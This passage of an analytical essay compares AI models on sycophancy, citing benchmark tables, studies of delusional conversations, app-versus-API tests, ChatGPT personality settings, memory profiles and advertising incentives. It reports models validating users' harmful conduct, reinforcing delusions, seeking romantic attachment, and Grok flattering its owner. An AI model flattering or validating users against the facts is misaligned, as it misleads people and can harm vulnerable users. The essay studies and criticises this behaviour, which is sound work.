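| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.6% | 25.3% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 67.4% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5 | 90.9% | 56.6% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.3% | 70.7% | 76.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 94.2% | 70.0% | 81.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | 24.3% | 77.4% |
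| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.6% | 21.6% | 79.8% |

The two small models at the bottom of the table, from Mistral and Alibaba, were among the least approving, so a low approval rate doesn't prove that a developer worked hard on candour.

GPT-5 explicitly approved of the action in 284 of its 6,421 replies about harmful actions, or 4.4%, which made it one of the least sycophantic models by this measure. But it also explicitly disapproved in just 218 replies, fewer than any other model, while Gemini did so in 1,728.

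In one example, a user planned to make someone wait for a video call without explaining why. Gemini called the plan passive-aggressive. GPT-5 said it was fine to set that boundary and offered some wording. If GPT-5 had supplied only the wording, the researchers would have left the reply out of the endorsement rate, even though the user would have learned nothing from it about how the other person might feel.

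Cheng and colleagues collected these answers between March and August 2025. The companies have since replaced most of the models, so the table is better evidence of how widely models can differ than of which one to choose now.

### Why the rankings disagree

Tests of sycophancy measure at least four kinds of behaviour, so the same model can rank well on one test and badly on another, as Gemini does on ELEPHANT and SycEval.

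| What the test measures | What counts as sycophantic | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Factual caving | Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | Whether the model approves of bad conduct |
| Validation of conduct | Approving of behaviour that others condemn | Whether it holds to facts under pressure |
| Praise | Complimenting the user or the question | Whether the advice itself is sound |
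| Encouragement of delusion | Supporting beliefs that have lost touch with reality | Whether it tells a healthy person that his plan is bad |

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates regressive sycophancy, in which a model moves from a right answer to a wrong one after pushback, from progressive sycophancy, in which it moves from wrong to right. Factual caving needs a careful definition because a model that never changed its answers would show no regressive sycophancy, but would also keep its wrong answers when users corrected them.

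Some older tests of whether models cave on factual questions no longer distinguish the best models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used a test that covers changing answers under pressure, mirroring opinions and accepting false premises, and found sycophancy close to zero with or without the method under study. On the ELEPHANT benchmark, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 validated the user in 80% of personal advice questions when it used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, compared with 30% for humans. The sample was only ten questions, so the 80% is very uncertain. Still, a developer could truthfully advertise that its model stands by the facts when the same model might tell a man who skipped his brother's wedding that he owes no apology.

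Results for praise differ again. In *The Age of AI Flattery*, Rozado simulated 2,400 conversations about everyday topics such as travel and relationships. After each model's first answer, a simulated user objected, and another model checked the reply for hints of flattery. The flattery rate ranged from about 10% for some models to more than 50% for others. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 flattered users more often than GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

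That looks like a trend toward flattery, whereas *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found no clear trend in its own flattery ratings. The results may differ because Rozado looked at replies to an objection, while the larger study rated replies to an opening message. Rozado calls his experiment informal, and a reply that opens with "insightful point" can still reject the point. When his simulated users made implausible claims about water-powered engines or mind control, between 3% and 20% of replies offered some validation.

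### Replaying delusional conversations

Some of the largest differences between models appear when users are losing touch with reality. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used conversations from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to chatbots. They gave each model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. When they tested later messages, they kept the chatbot's original replies in the history instead of the model's own, so every model faced the same history. Another model checked the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest in the user.

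The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour in 86.2% of the scored replies. The rate was 15.6% for GPT-5.4, 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 70% for Grok 4.20 without its reasoning mode. That version of Grok also had the highest rates of relationship-seeking behaviour (53.4%) and of facilitating harm (11.6%), but Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most sycophantic by the study's measure, at 37.6%.

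A small Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-9B, was the least sycophantic at 9.9%. But it discouraged harm in only 5% of the replies that the researchers checked for this, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. A model may score low on sycophancy because it says little about the user at all, but a user in danger also needs it to object.

Some failures also become more common in longer conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. With 100 extra messages, delusional behaviour rose by about 4 percentage points, but sycophancy showed no clear change. A developer could miss these increases by testing only single questions, or by testing long conversations only for sycophancy.

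Moore and colleagues advise against comparing different companies' models, because the models came out at different times. This applies especially to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already topped a public leaderboard in April 2025. The researchers also selected conversations that had gone badly, mostly with GPT-4o. When they reran GPT-4o on the same histories, its sycophancy rate was 35.5%, compared with 62.2% in the original transcripts. Much of the apparent improvement in other models could therefore come from the selection. The GPT-4o rerun, which showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of replies, is a better baseline for GPT-5.4 than the original transcripts.

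*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an earlier test with simulated users, gives some support to the poor result for Gemini 2.5. It scored models from 0, for bringing the user back to reality, to 2, for amplifying a delusion. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with 0.26, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.26 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.34. However, Gemini 1.5 Flash was among the models least likely to approve of harmful actions in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. Google may have made Gemini more sycophantic between versions, or challenging a user's conduct and challenging a delusion may be separate skills.

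### The app and the model behind it

Researchers usually test models through an API, the connection that software developers use, rather than through the apps that ordinary customers use. In a consumer app, the company may add its own instructions, safety checks and memory of earlier conversations. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on APIs.

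The researchers gave the same prompts to 2026 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through both routes. One part of the test used 1,000 forum posts whose readers had blamed the writer. Another model checked whether each assistant's reply validated the user, softened its criticism or accepted the user's framing. In one post, a woman had mocked her boyfriend for not knowing a television show. Gemini cleared her of blame, with a "tiny" warning that she might be slightly at fault, depending on how hard she had mocked him.

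The other part used 1,000 conflicts, with each side giving its own account. In one conflict, a 15-year-old complains that his mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the second version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A model that tells both of them they did nothing wrong is agreeing with whoever is asking. This measure is unusually clean because it compares the model's two verdicts and needs no other model to interpret them.

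The apps were generally more sycophantic than the APIs. The largest difference was an odds ratio of 7.56, where the odds are the probability of a sycophantic reply divided by the probability of any other. The same ratio can mean a large or a modest difference in percentage points, depending on the API's rate. If 30% of API replies were sycophantic, about 76% of the app's would be. If the API rate were 80%, the app's would be about 97%.

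DeepSeek was the exception when judging conflicts. It cleared both sides in 82.3% of cases through the API, compared with 43% in the app. Random verdicts would clear both sides about 25% of the time. A ranking based on the API would therefore make DeepSeek's app look much worse than it is, but in most of the other comparisons it would make the app look better than it is.

Klem and Peters suspect that instructions to be warm and supportive explain part of the gap. If so, a developer can publish a good candour score for its model and then make the model somewhat less candid when adapting it for the public. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those instructions, because the companies may have changed several things at once.

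### Developers' figures and outside figures

Test results support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o with respect to praise. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested both models in conversations with simulated users. Klem and Peters report that the average intensity of praise fell from 1.98 with GPT-4o to 0.77 with GPT-5 through the API, and from 1.66 to 0.78 in ChatGPT. Human reviewers still had some concerns, and one noticed that GPT-5 had redirected a user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence.

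The evidence on advice gives the claim little support. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5's endorsement rate on advice questions was 90.9%, almost the same as GPT-4o's 91.3%. GPT-5 also gave an explicit verdict about twice as often, so it explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned in 39% of all its replies, compared with 19% for GPT-4o. OpenAI could therefore accurately describe GPT-5 as less effusive even though the model still told users they were right.

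The outside evidence on Anthropic is also mixed. Opus 4.7 did better than Grok 4.20 in Anthropic's own sycophancy test, and Moore and colleagues found more relationship-seeking behaviour in Grok. But Opus 4.7 showed that behaviour in 27.0% of replies, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5.4 and 13.6% for Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5. Expressing affection for users is different from agreeing with them, so this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's sycophancy score, but it does mean the score is a poor guide to how the model treats someone who is becoming attached to it.

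Google made its promise about Gemini 3, so the poor results for Gemini 2.5 don't refute it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score in Anthropic's test is evidence against the promise, though a competitor chose and ran the test.

Claude's results come closest to those expected of a provider that sets itself apart by being candid. Sonnet 3.7 approved of users' conduct less often than most models, and Sonnet 4 did best on delusions. But in Anthropic's own figures, Opus 4.7 is about level with OpenAI's models on sycophancy, which suggests that any lead was small or didn't last.

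### Grok's praise of Elon Musk

In November 2025, users shared replies in which Grok ranked Musk's intellect among the greatest in history and rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said people had manipulated Grok with "adversarial prompting".

This flattery favoured the company's owner rather than the user, so it was not sycophancy in the usual sense, and ordinary sycophancy tests would miss it. A model could criticise every user's business plan and still give biased answers about its owner, his companies and their rivals. Competition for users gives a provider little reason to build in such a bias, because most customers gain nothing from it.

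Musk's explanation doesn't justify the advertising. Grok was biased if it praised him without much encouragement, and if users talked it into the praise, it said what they wanted it to say, which a truth-seeking assistant should resist. The later results for Grok 4.20 matter more to customers because they concern how Grok treats its users. In the tests by Anthropic and by Moore and colleagues, Grok 4.20 did worse than models whose makers advertise truth-seeking less prominently.

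### Whether a customer would notice

Few customers could detect the differences in ordinary advice. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an endorsement rate of 78.5%, and GPT-4o had one of 91.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, a customer would need about 120 explicit verdicts from each model. Only about 22% of their replies contained one, so the customer would have to ask each model around 550 questions. Asking both models one question a day would take a year and a half, and both would probably be withdrawn before then.

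The differences between models on delusions are large enough to notice in a single conversation. In ten replies, Grok 4.20 would show delusional behaviour about seven times and GPT-5.4 once or twice. But the person having that conversation would find it hard to recognise the problem, and most customers will never have such a conversation.

An organisation that regularly tested the apps and published the results could help customers more. Klem and Peters have released the software they used to put the same questions to several apps automatically, so a consumer magazine could repeat the comparison after every major update. The magazine would need to report praise, approval of conduct and resistance to delusion separately. If it combined them into one score, a developer could improve its rank by cutting praise, which is the easiest of the three to change.

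## Whether users who want criticism and users who want validation get different products

Customers who can't tell candour from flattery might still get the assistant they want if some other difference between them led them to different products. They differ in who pays for the assistant, which settings they choose, and whether they buy a work tool or a companion. Providers already sell different products based on all three, but it is much less certain that those products differ in candour.

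### Who loses money when the assistant is wrong

A company that uses an assistant to check contracts loses money when the assistant misses a bad clause, even if nobody notices for a year. Suppose the company pays $30 a month for each of 100 employees, or $36,000 a year. If a more critical assistant prevented one extra $40,000 mistake a year, the company could pay double and still save money. A payroll clerk with a $20 monthly subscription brings his provider $240 a year, and the provider's accounts don't include the savings he loses on umbrellas.

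This suggests that assistants for professionals should be more candid. In *The case for regulating AI companions*, Goedecke applied the same reasoning to two OpenAI models from 2025. Flattery attracts casual users, for whom GPT-4o was the free default, but it would have made o3 less useful to the programmers and researchers it served. He expected Anthropic and Google to avoid the problem because most of their users were developers.

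Goedecke had used GPT-4o little when he formed his impression of it, sending it perhaps two messages that year. Google is also a poor example now that its Gemini app has a billion monthly users, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly in two tests of delusional conversations.

Anthropic is a better test of the theory that the source of revenue largely determines candour. Anthropic says in *Claude is a space to think* that its revenue comes from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions, but doesn't give the share of each. OpenAI gets about 40% of its revenue from businesses, according to the PYMNTS figures given earlier, so it still depends more on consumers. If the theory were right, Claude should flatter people clearly less than ChatGPT does. But in Anthropic's own test, Opus 4.7 was about as sycophantic as OpenAI's models.

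There is no direct evidence that business buyers choose an assistant for its candour. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*, attributes Anthropic's popularity with businesses to its coding tools and its reputation for AI safety. A buyer who values safety may want frank answers, but may equally worry about data leaks or legal trouble.

If a company asks its staff which assistant to buy, a bookkeeper may recommend the one that praised her spreadsheet. The company's interest in candour then affects the purchase only if somebody tests the assistants on work with known errors.

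When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna in Work and Codex, its tools for professional tasks and programming, it described them as separate from the models in the Chat tab. It could therefore make its work models more willing to disagree with users without annoying Chat users. However, its release notes describe improvements in coding, computer use and professional work, and don't mention disagreement.

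### Advertising and the ad-free promise

Early in 2026 OpenAI announced plans to put ads in some versions of ChatGPT. Days later Anthropic promised to keep Claude ad-free, as Slashdot's *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free* reported. Anthropic gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the likely cause, such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic says even ads beside the conversation would give the company a reason to keep people talking.

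Advertising is a particular problem for candour because bad news often leaves the user with nothing to buy. If an assistant encourages the clerk to resign and start a business, he needs a website, a delivery service and a business bank account, none of which he needs if it persuades him to keep his job.

OpenAI has promised that advertisements won't influence ChatGPT's answers. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* calls this one of several "surface-level" principles. The promise should stop advertisers from paying for recommendations. But a company could keep it and still release whichever version of a model earns the most advertising money, which might be the more encouraging one.

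Anthropic's promise to keep Claude ad-free has limits too. The company says it will explain its reasons if it ever needs to reconsider, and Forrester expects Claude's ad-free status to be temporary. Anthropic also wants Claude to handle purchases on users' behalf. If it took a commission, it would gain when Claude encouraged people to buy, even without advertisements. An ad-free provider also needs subscribers to renew, so it may still have reason to please them.

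Few consumers seem willing to pay to avoid advertising. In a Forrester poll of 409 users of AI services that answer questions, 83% said they would keep using free versions that carried advertisements, and 6%, or about 25 people, said they would switch to a paid one. People may not do what they told the poll, and it asked about advertising, not candour. But if free users mostly stay, who pays will depend on income as well as taste. Someone who wants criticism but can't afford $20 a month would be left with the free version, which earns money from users' attention.

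### What the Candid setting changes

ChatGPT users can choose the assistant's style. OpenAI added Candid, Professional and Quirky options with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and controls for warmth and enthusiasm on 19 December, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's current guide also lists Friendly, Efficient and Cynical personalities. xAI went further and gave Grok characters that act as companions.

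OpenAI's guide to ChatGPT's personalities recommends Candid for checking plans and drafts when "sugarcoating would get in the way", and says it clearly points out risks, gaps and trade-offs. The guide also says that a personality affects only how ChatGPT communicates. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because if Candid mentions a risk that Friendly leaves out, the two differ in content. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* tells software developers, who write their own instructions, that defining a personality helps control "decision-making style" as well as the length and structure of answers.

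OpenAI's sample answers suggest that the settings mostly reach the same conclusions. When a user asks if they are overthinking a message that someone read an hour ago, Candid and Friendly both begin with "Probably", and Professional says yes. The openings differ more when the user asks whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket. Default begins with "Technically… maybe" and Candid with "not really", although Default then lists difficulties.

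In OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, an example meant to illustrate tone also changes the content of the advice. A user asks for tips on preparing for a job interview. The less warm answer recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics, while the warmer one leaves out both and begins with "You've got this". Such illustrations are weak evidence of how the controls work in practice. None of the samples involves a bad plan or a user who has treated somebody badly, the cases where a customer would most want to know whether Candid differs from Friendly.

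There appears to be no published test of ChatGPT's own settings on such cases. The closest evidence is *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini under different written instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement but remain respectful. The strongly sycophantic version was told to agree even when the facts were against the user, and the ordinary version had no special instructions. The paper measured how often each version agreed with opinions that users stated, and how accurate its answers were when a user repeatedly argued for a different answer.

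| Version | Agreed with stated opinions | Accurate under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

A provider could therefore sell candour and flattery from the same model by changing its instructions. But the researchers told each version directly how to weigh accuracy against agreement, so the differences are probably much larger than a tone setting would produce.

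*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) is closer to a test of tone, since it varied how agreeable a character the model had to play. Across 13 small open models, more agreeable characters tended to validate opinions more. The effect was much stronger in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B than in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and for some models, playing a character reduced sycophancy compared with a generic prompt. A Friendly setting's effect on the content of advice may therefore depend on the model and change with the next update.

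Naveed and Fain also tested what people thought of the versions. They had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, and 198 others get feedback on emails they had written. They randomly assigned each person to one of the three versions or to a mildly sycophantic one. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But the sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions.

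These ratings are weak evidence about demand for a Candid setting, because nobody in the studies chose it. People who ask for criticism may enjoy it more than people who are randomly assigned it. With only about 50 people per version, each study could also have missed a modest preference for extra flattery.

### How many people choose a setting

OpenAI has given a usage figure for only one ChatGPT personality, Nerdy, which it no longer offers. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) says that Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses. If the other six personalities offered at the time had been as popular as Nerdy, the seven would together have produced 17.5%, and the default more than 80%. Candid may have been more popular than Nerdy, but the default probably still determines how much criticism most people get.

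Nerdy also shows that a provider can struggle to keep one setting's behaviour out of the others. OpenAI trained the personality with a special reward that happened to favour metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. Nerdy accounted for two thirds of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. But during training, creature metaphors also became more common without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026.

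If training rewarded reassurance, the habit could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice than goblins. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy. Its criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers to users that "validate their views". The researchers, most of them at Meta, then trained a small model to score well on those criteria. This model wrongly agreed with users 6 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria for the opposite value.

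The researchers tested 20 values, selected because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and supportiveness had the largest effect. The average difference was 3 points. Still, a company that trains a Friendly setting to be supportive could easily teach it to agree, and customers who chose Candid could get some of that agreement too.

### Memory adapts without asking

Users have to look for a personality setting, but memory can change an assistant's answers even if they never choose one. Toner's *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* describes assistants that store past conversations or summaries of them and draw on them later. OpenAI says a saved preference that conflicts with a chosen personality may also override or reduce that personality's visible traits. If ChatGPT has saved the clerk's earlier request for gentle feedback, its answers may be less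 blunt even though he has chosen the Candid personality.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect of such information by giving 14 models 3,298 messages designed to get them to agree with an invented user. They tested each message with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user, and with long conversations preceding it. Another model judged whether each reply failed to challenge a claim that needed correction, so warranted agreement didn't count against a model.

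| What the model saw before the message | Change in wrongful agreement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

A different person's profile made little difference, so the effect depended on what the profile revealed about the user. If the same pattern holds in real products, memory will make assistants more agreeable to some users than to others, without either group asking for it. A programmer with a history of debugging would get a slightly less agreeable assistant, and someone who confides in it every night would get a more agreeable one.

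Even without a profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed unreceptive to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it.

The users and their profiles were artificial, and real memories are often sparse or out of date, so the figures don't show how often memory causes harm in practice. The effect of a profile ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, except in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model is bad at building profiles. A provider can probably offer memory without much added sycophancy if it tests for the problem.

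Providers have good commercial reasons to offer memory. Simo writes in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that many ChatGPT subscribers consider better memory one of its most valuable features. When OpenAI made its default model more personal in May 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers got the enhanced personalisation first (Axios, *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, 2026). Paying customers may therefore get more tailored agreement than free ones, which would contradict the idea that paying users get more candour.

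### Companions and work assistants

Companion apps come closest to a separate product for people who want validation. Replika advertises itself as always on the user's side, as Tech Policy Press' *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable* notes. People create and share chatbots on Character.AI, and Goedecke reports that simulated partners and families are among the popular ones. xAI, a major developer, also offers companions in Grok. People who want validation can choose these apps, but they would be unlikely to choose Replika for work that needs scrutiny, such as auditing a tax return.

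However, a companion app can be warm without being sycophantic, and a slogan about being on someone's side doesn't show what the app says when that person is wrong. To show that companion apps sell validation, researchers would have to give them the same quarrels they give work assistants and compare the judgments.

Far fewer people seem to use AI regularly for companionship than use AI assistants. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 8% turned to AI for companionship weekly, but that figure includes users of general assistants, so the share who regularly used a dedicated companion app was probably smaller.

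General assistants also attract people who want a companion, including the million or so whom OpenAI estimated to be unusually attached to ChatGPT. Goedecke predicted that OpenAI would compete with xAI in the companion market if Grok's companions proved profitable, and Altman's later plan to allow erotic conversations for adults was a step in that direction. The same app can therefore check a user's contracts and serve as a confidant, which makes it hard to separate products by purpose.

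### The same person on a different evening

A programmer may want severe criticism of her code at work and comfort after a quarrel that evening. Simo writes that, according to OpenAI's research, most people need both directness and empathy, and want one assistant that adapts its tone to the conversation rather than several personalities to switch between. Simo gives no figures, and OpenAI benefits from that conclusion because it sells one assistant for everything.

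Other evidence supports the idea that tastes depend on the subject. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used three collections of people's choices between answers to measure how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one. On Chatbot Arena, the margin was 7.8 percentage points for disputed factual claims and 19.6 for disputed moral or personal ones. In Anthropic's data it was 9.8 and 14.7, and in a collection from five countries it was 1.1 and 3.3. The margin was larger for moral or personal claims in all three, but different people took part in different conversations, so the figures can't show that the same person's preference changes with the topic.

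ChatGPT's settings don't fit such tastes well, because a personality applies to every conversation, including old ones. A TechRadar reviewer who uses ChatGPT for both data analysis and idle conversation wanted different personalities for different chats (*ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*). Since late October 2026, according to OpenAI, the phone apps have let people switch between two accounts with separate memories and settings. The programmer could keep a candid account for code and a friendly one for evenings, though few people are likely to go to that trouble.

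Simo's solution is an assistant that is more empathetic about health and relationships and more direct about searches and copywriting. Most users would probably like this, but it is risky because people can check the direct answers but not the gentle ones. The assistant would be gentlest with the man who skipped his brother's wedding just when he needed to hear that he owed an apology. He would still hear it if only the tone changed. But people in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues liked being told they were right even in a neutral tone, so an assistant that learned from their ratings could soften its verdict as well.

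### Whether people should be free to choose validation

Some people say validation helps them. In the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues studied, users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming answers for emotional support, and the researchers argue against removing sycophancy entirely. A reader who commented on Simo's post had turned to a chatbot while recovering from psychological abuse, and said its reliable support left them more patience for other people. The reader also warned that if careful companies refuse to meet this need, less scrupulous ones will.

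Another commenter wants pushback from people but consistency from tools, and finds it paternalistic when a model pushes back while there is work to finish. This preference is reasonable. The clerk may also have heard enough criticism from his family and want only help with a logo. An assistant can help him with it without judging the business, as long as it doesn't tell him the business is sound.

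These accounts come from people who were pleased with the result, but others on Reddit described harm. One user with health anxiety said ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request and made the anxiety worse. Another described people who cut themselves off from friends because ChatGPT kept telling them they were right. Someone choosing a setting can't easily know which group they will end up in.

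Letting people choose does most harm if those who need criticism are the ones who avoid it. Suppose the default setting warns 60% of people with bad plans, a candid setting warns 90% and a validating one 30%. If a share $v$ of the people with bad plans choose validation and the rest choose candour, the share who get a warning is

$$W = 0.9(1-v) + 0.3v = 0.9 - 0.6v$$

In this invented example, when half of users choose validation, 60% get a warning, the same share as under the default. When 80% choose it, only 42% get a warning. When 30% choose it, 72% do, and choice has made people better informed. The dispute depends heavily on $v$, the share who choose validation, which nobody seems to have measured. There is some reason to fear that it is high, since people who are sure of a bad plan have little reason to ask for a second opinion.

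Simo accepts that choice needs a limit. She writes that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, but that this would clearly be a bad idea. She says OpenAI still debates where to set that limit. Her example concerns what is good for the person choosing, but a user's choice to be flattered can also affect people who had no say in it, such as the brother of the man who skipped the wedding.

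Goedecke wants regulation because he thinks a large company that pursues revenue and engagement can't avoid moving toward sycophancy. He overstates this, since OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that users kept returning to, and later retired the model over their protests. But a company has to keep acting against its own usage figures while rivals tempt its customers away, and a rule that applied to all of them would make that easier.

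A modest rule would let people choose any tone but require providers to disclose whether each setting changes the substance of advice. Someone who picks Friendly because he dislikes curt answers has not agreed to go without the warning that he will lose money on every umbrella. Providers could check this cheaply by submitting the clerk's plan a few hundred times under each setting and counting how often the answers mention the supplier's price. Outsiders could run the same check with the software Klem and Peters released for testing apps.
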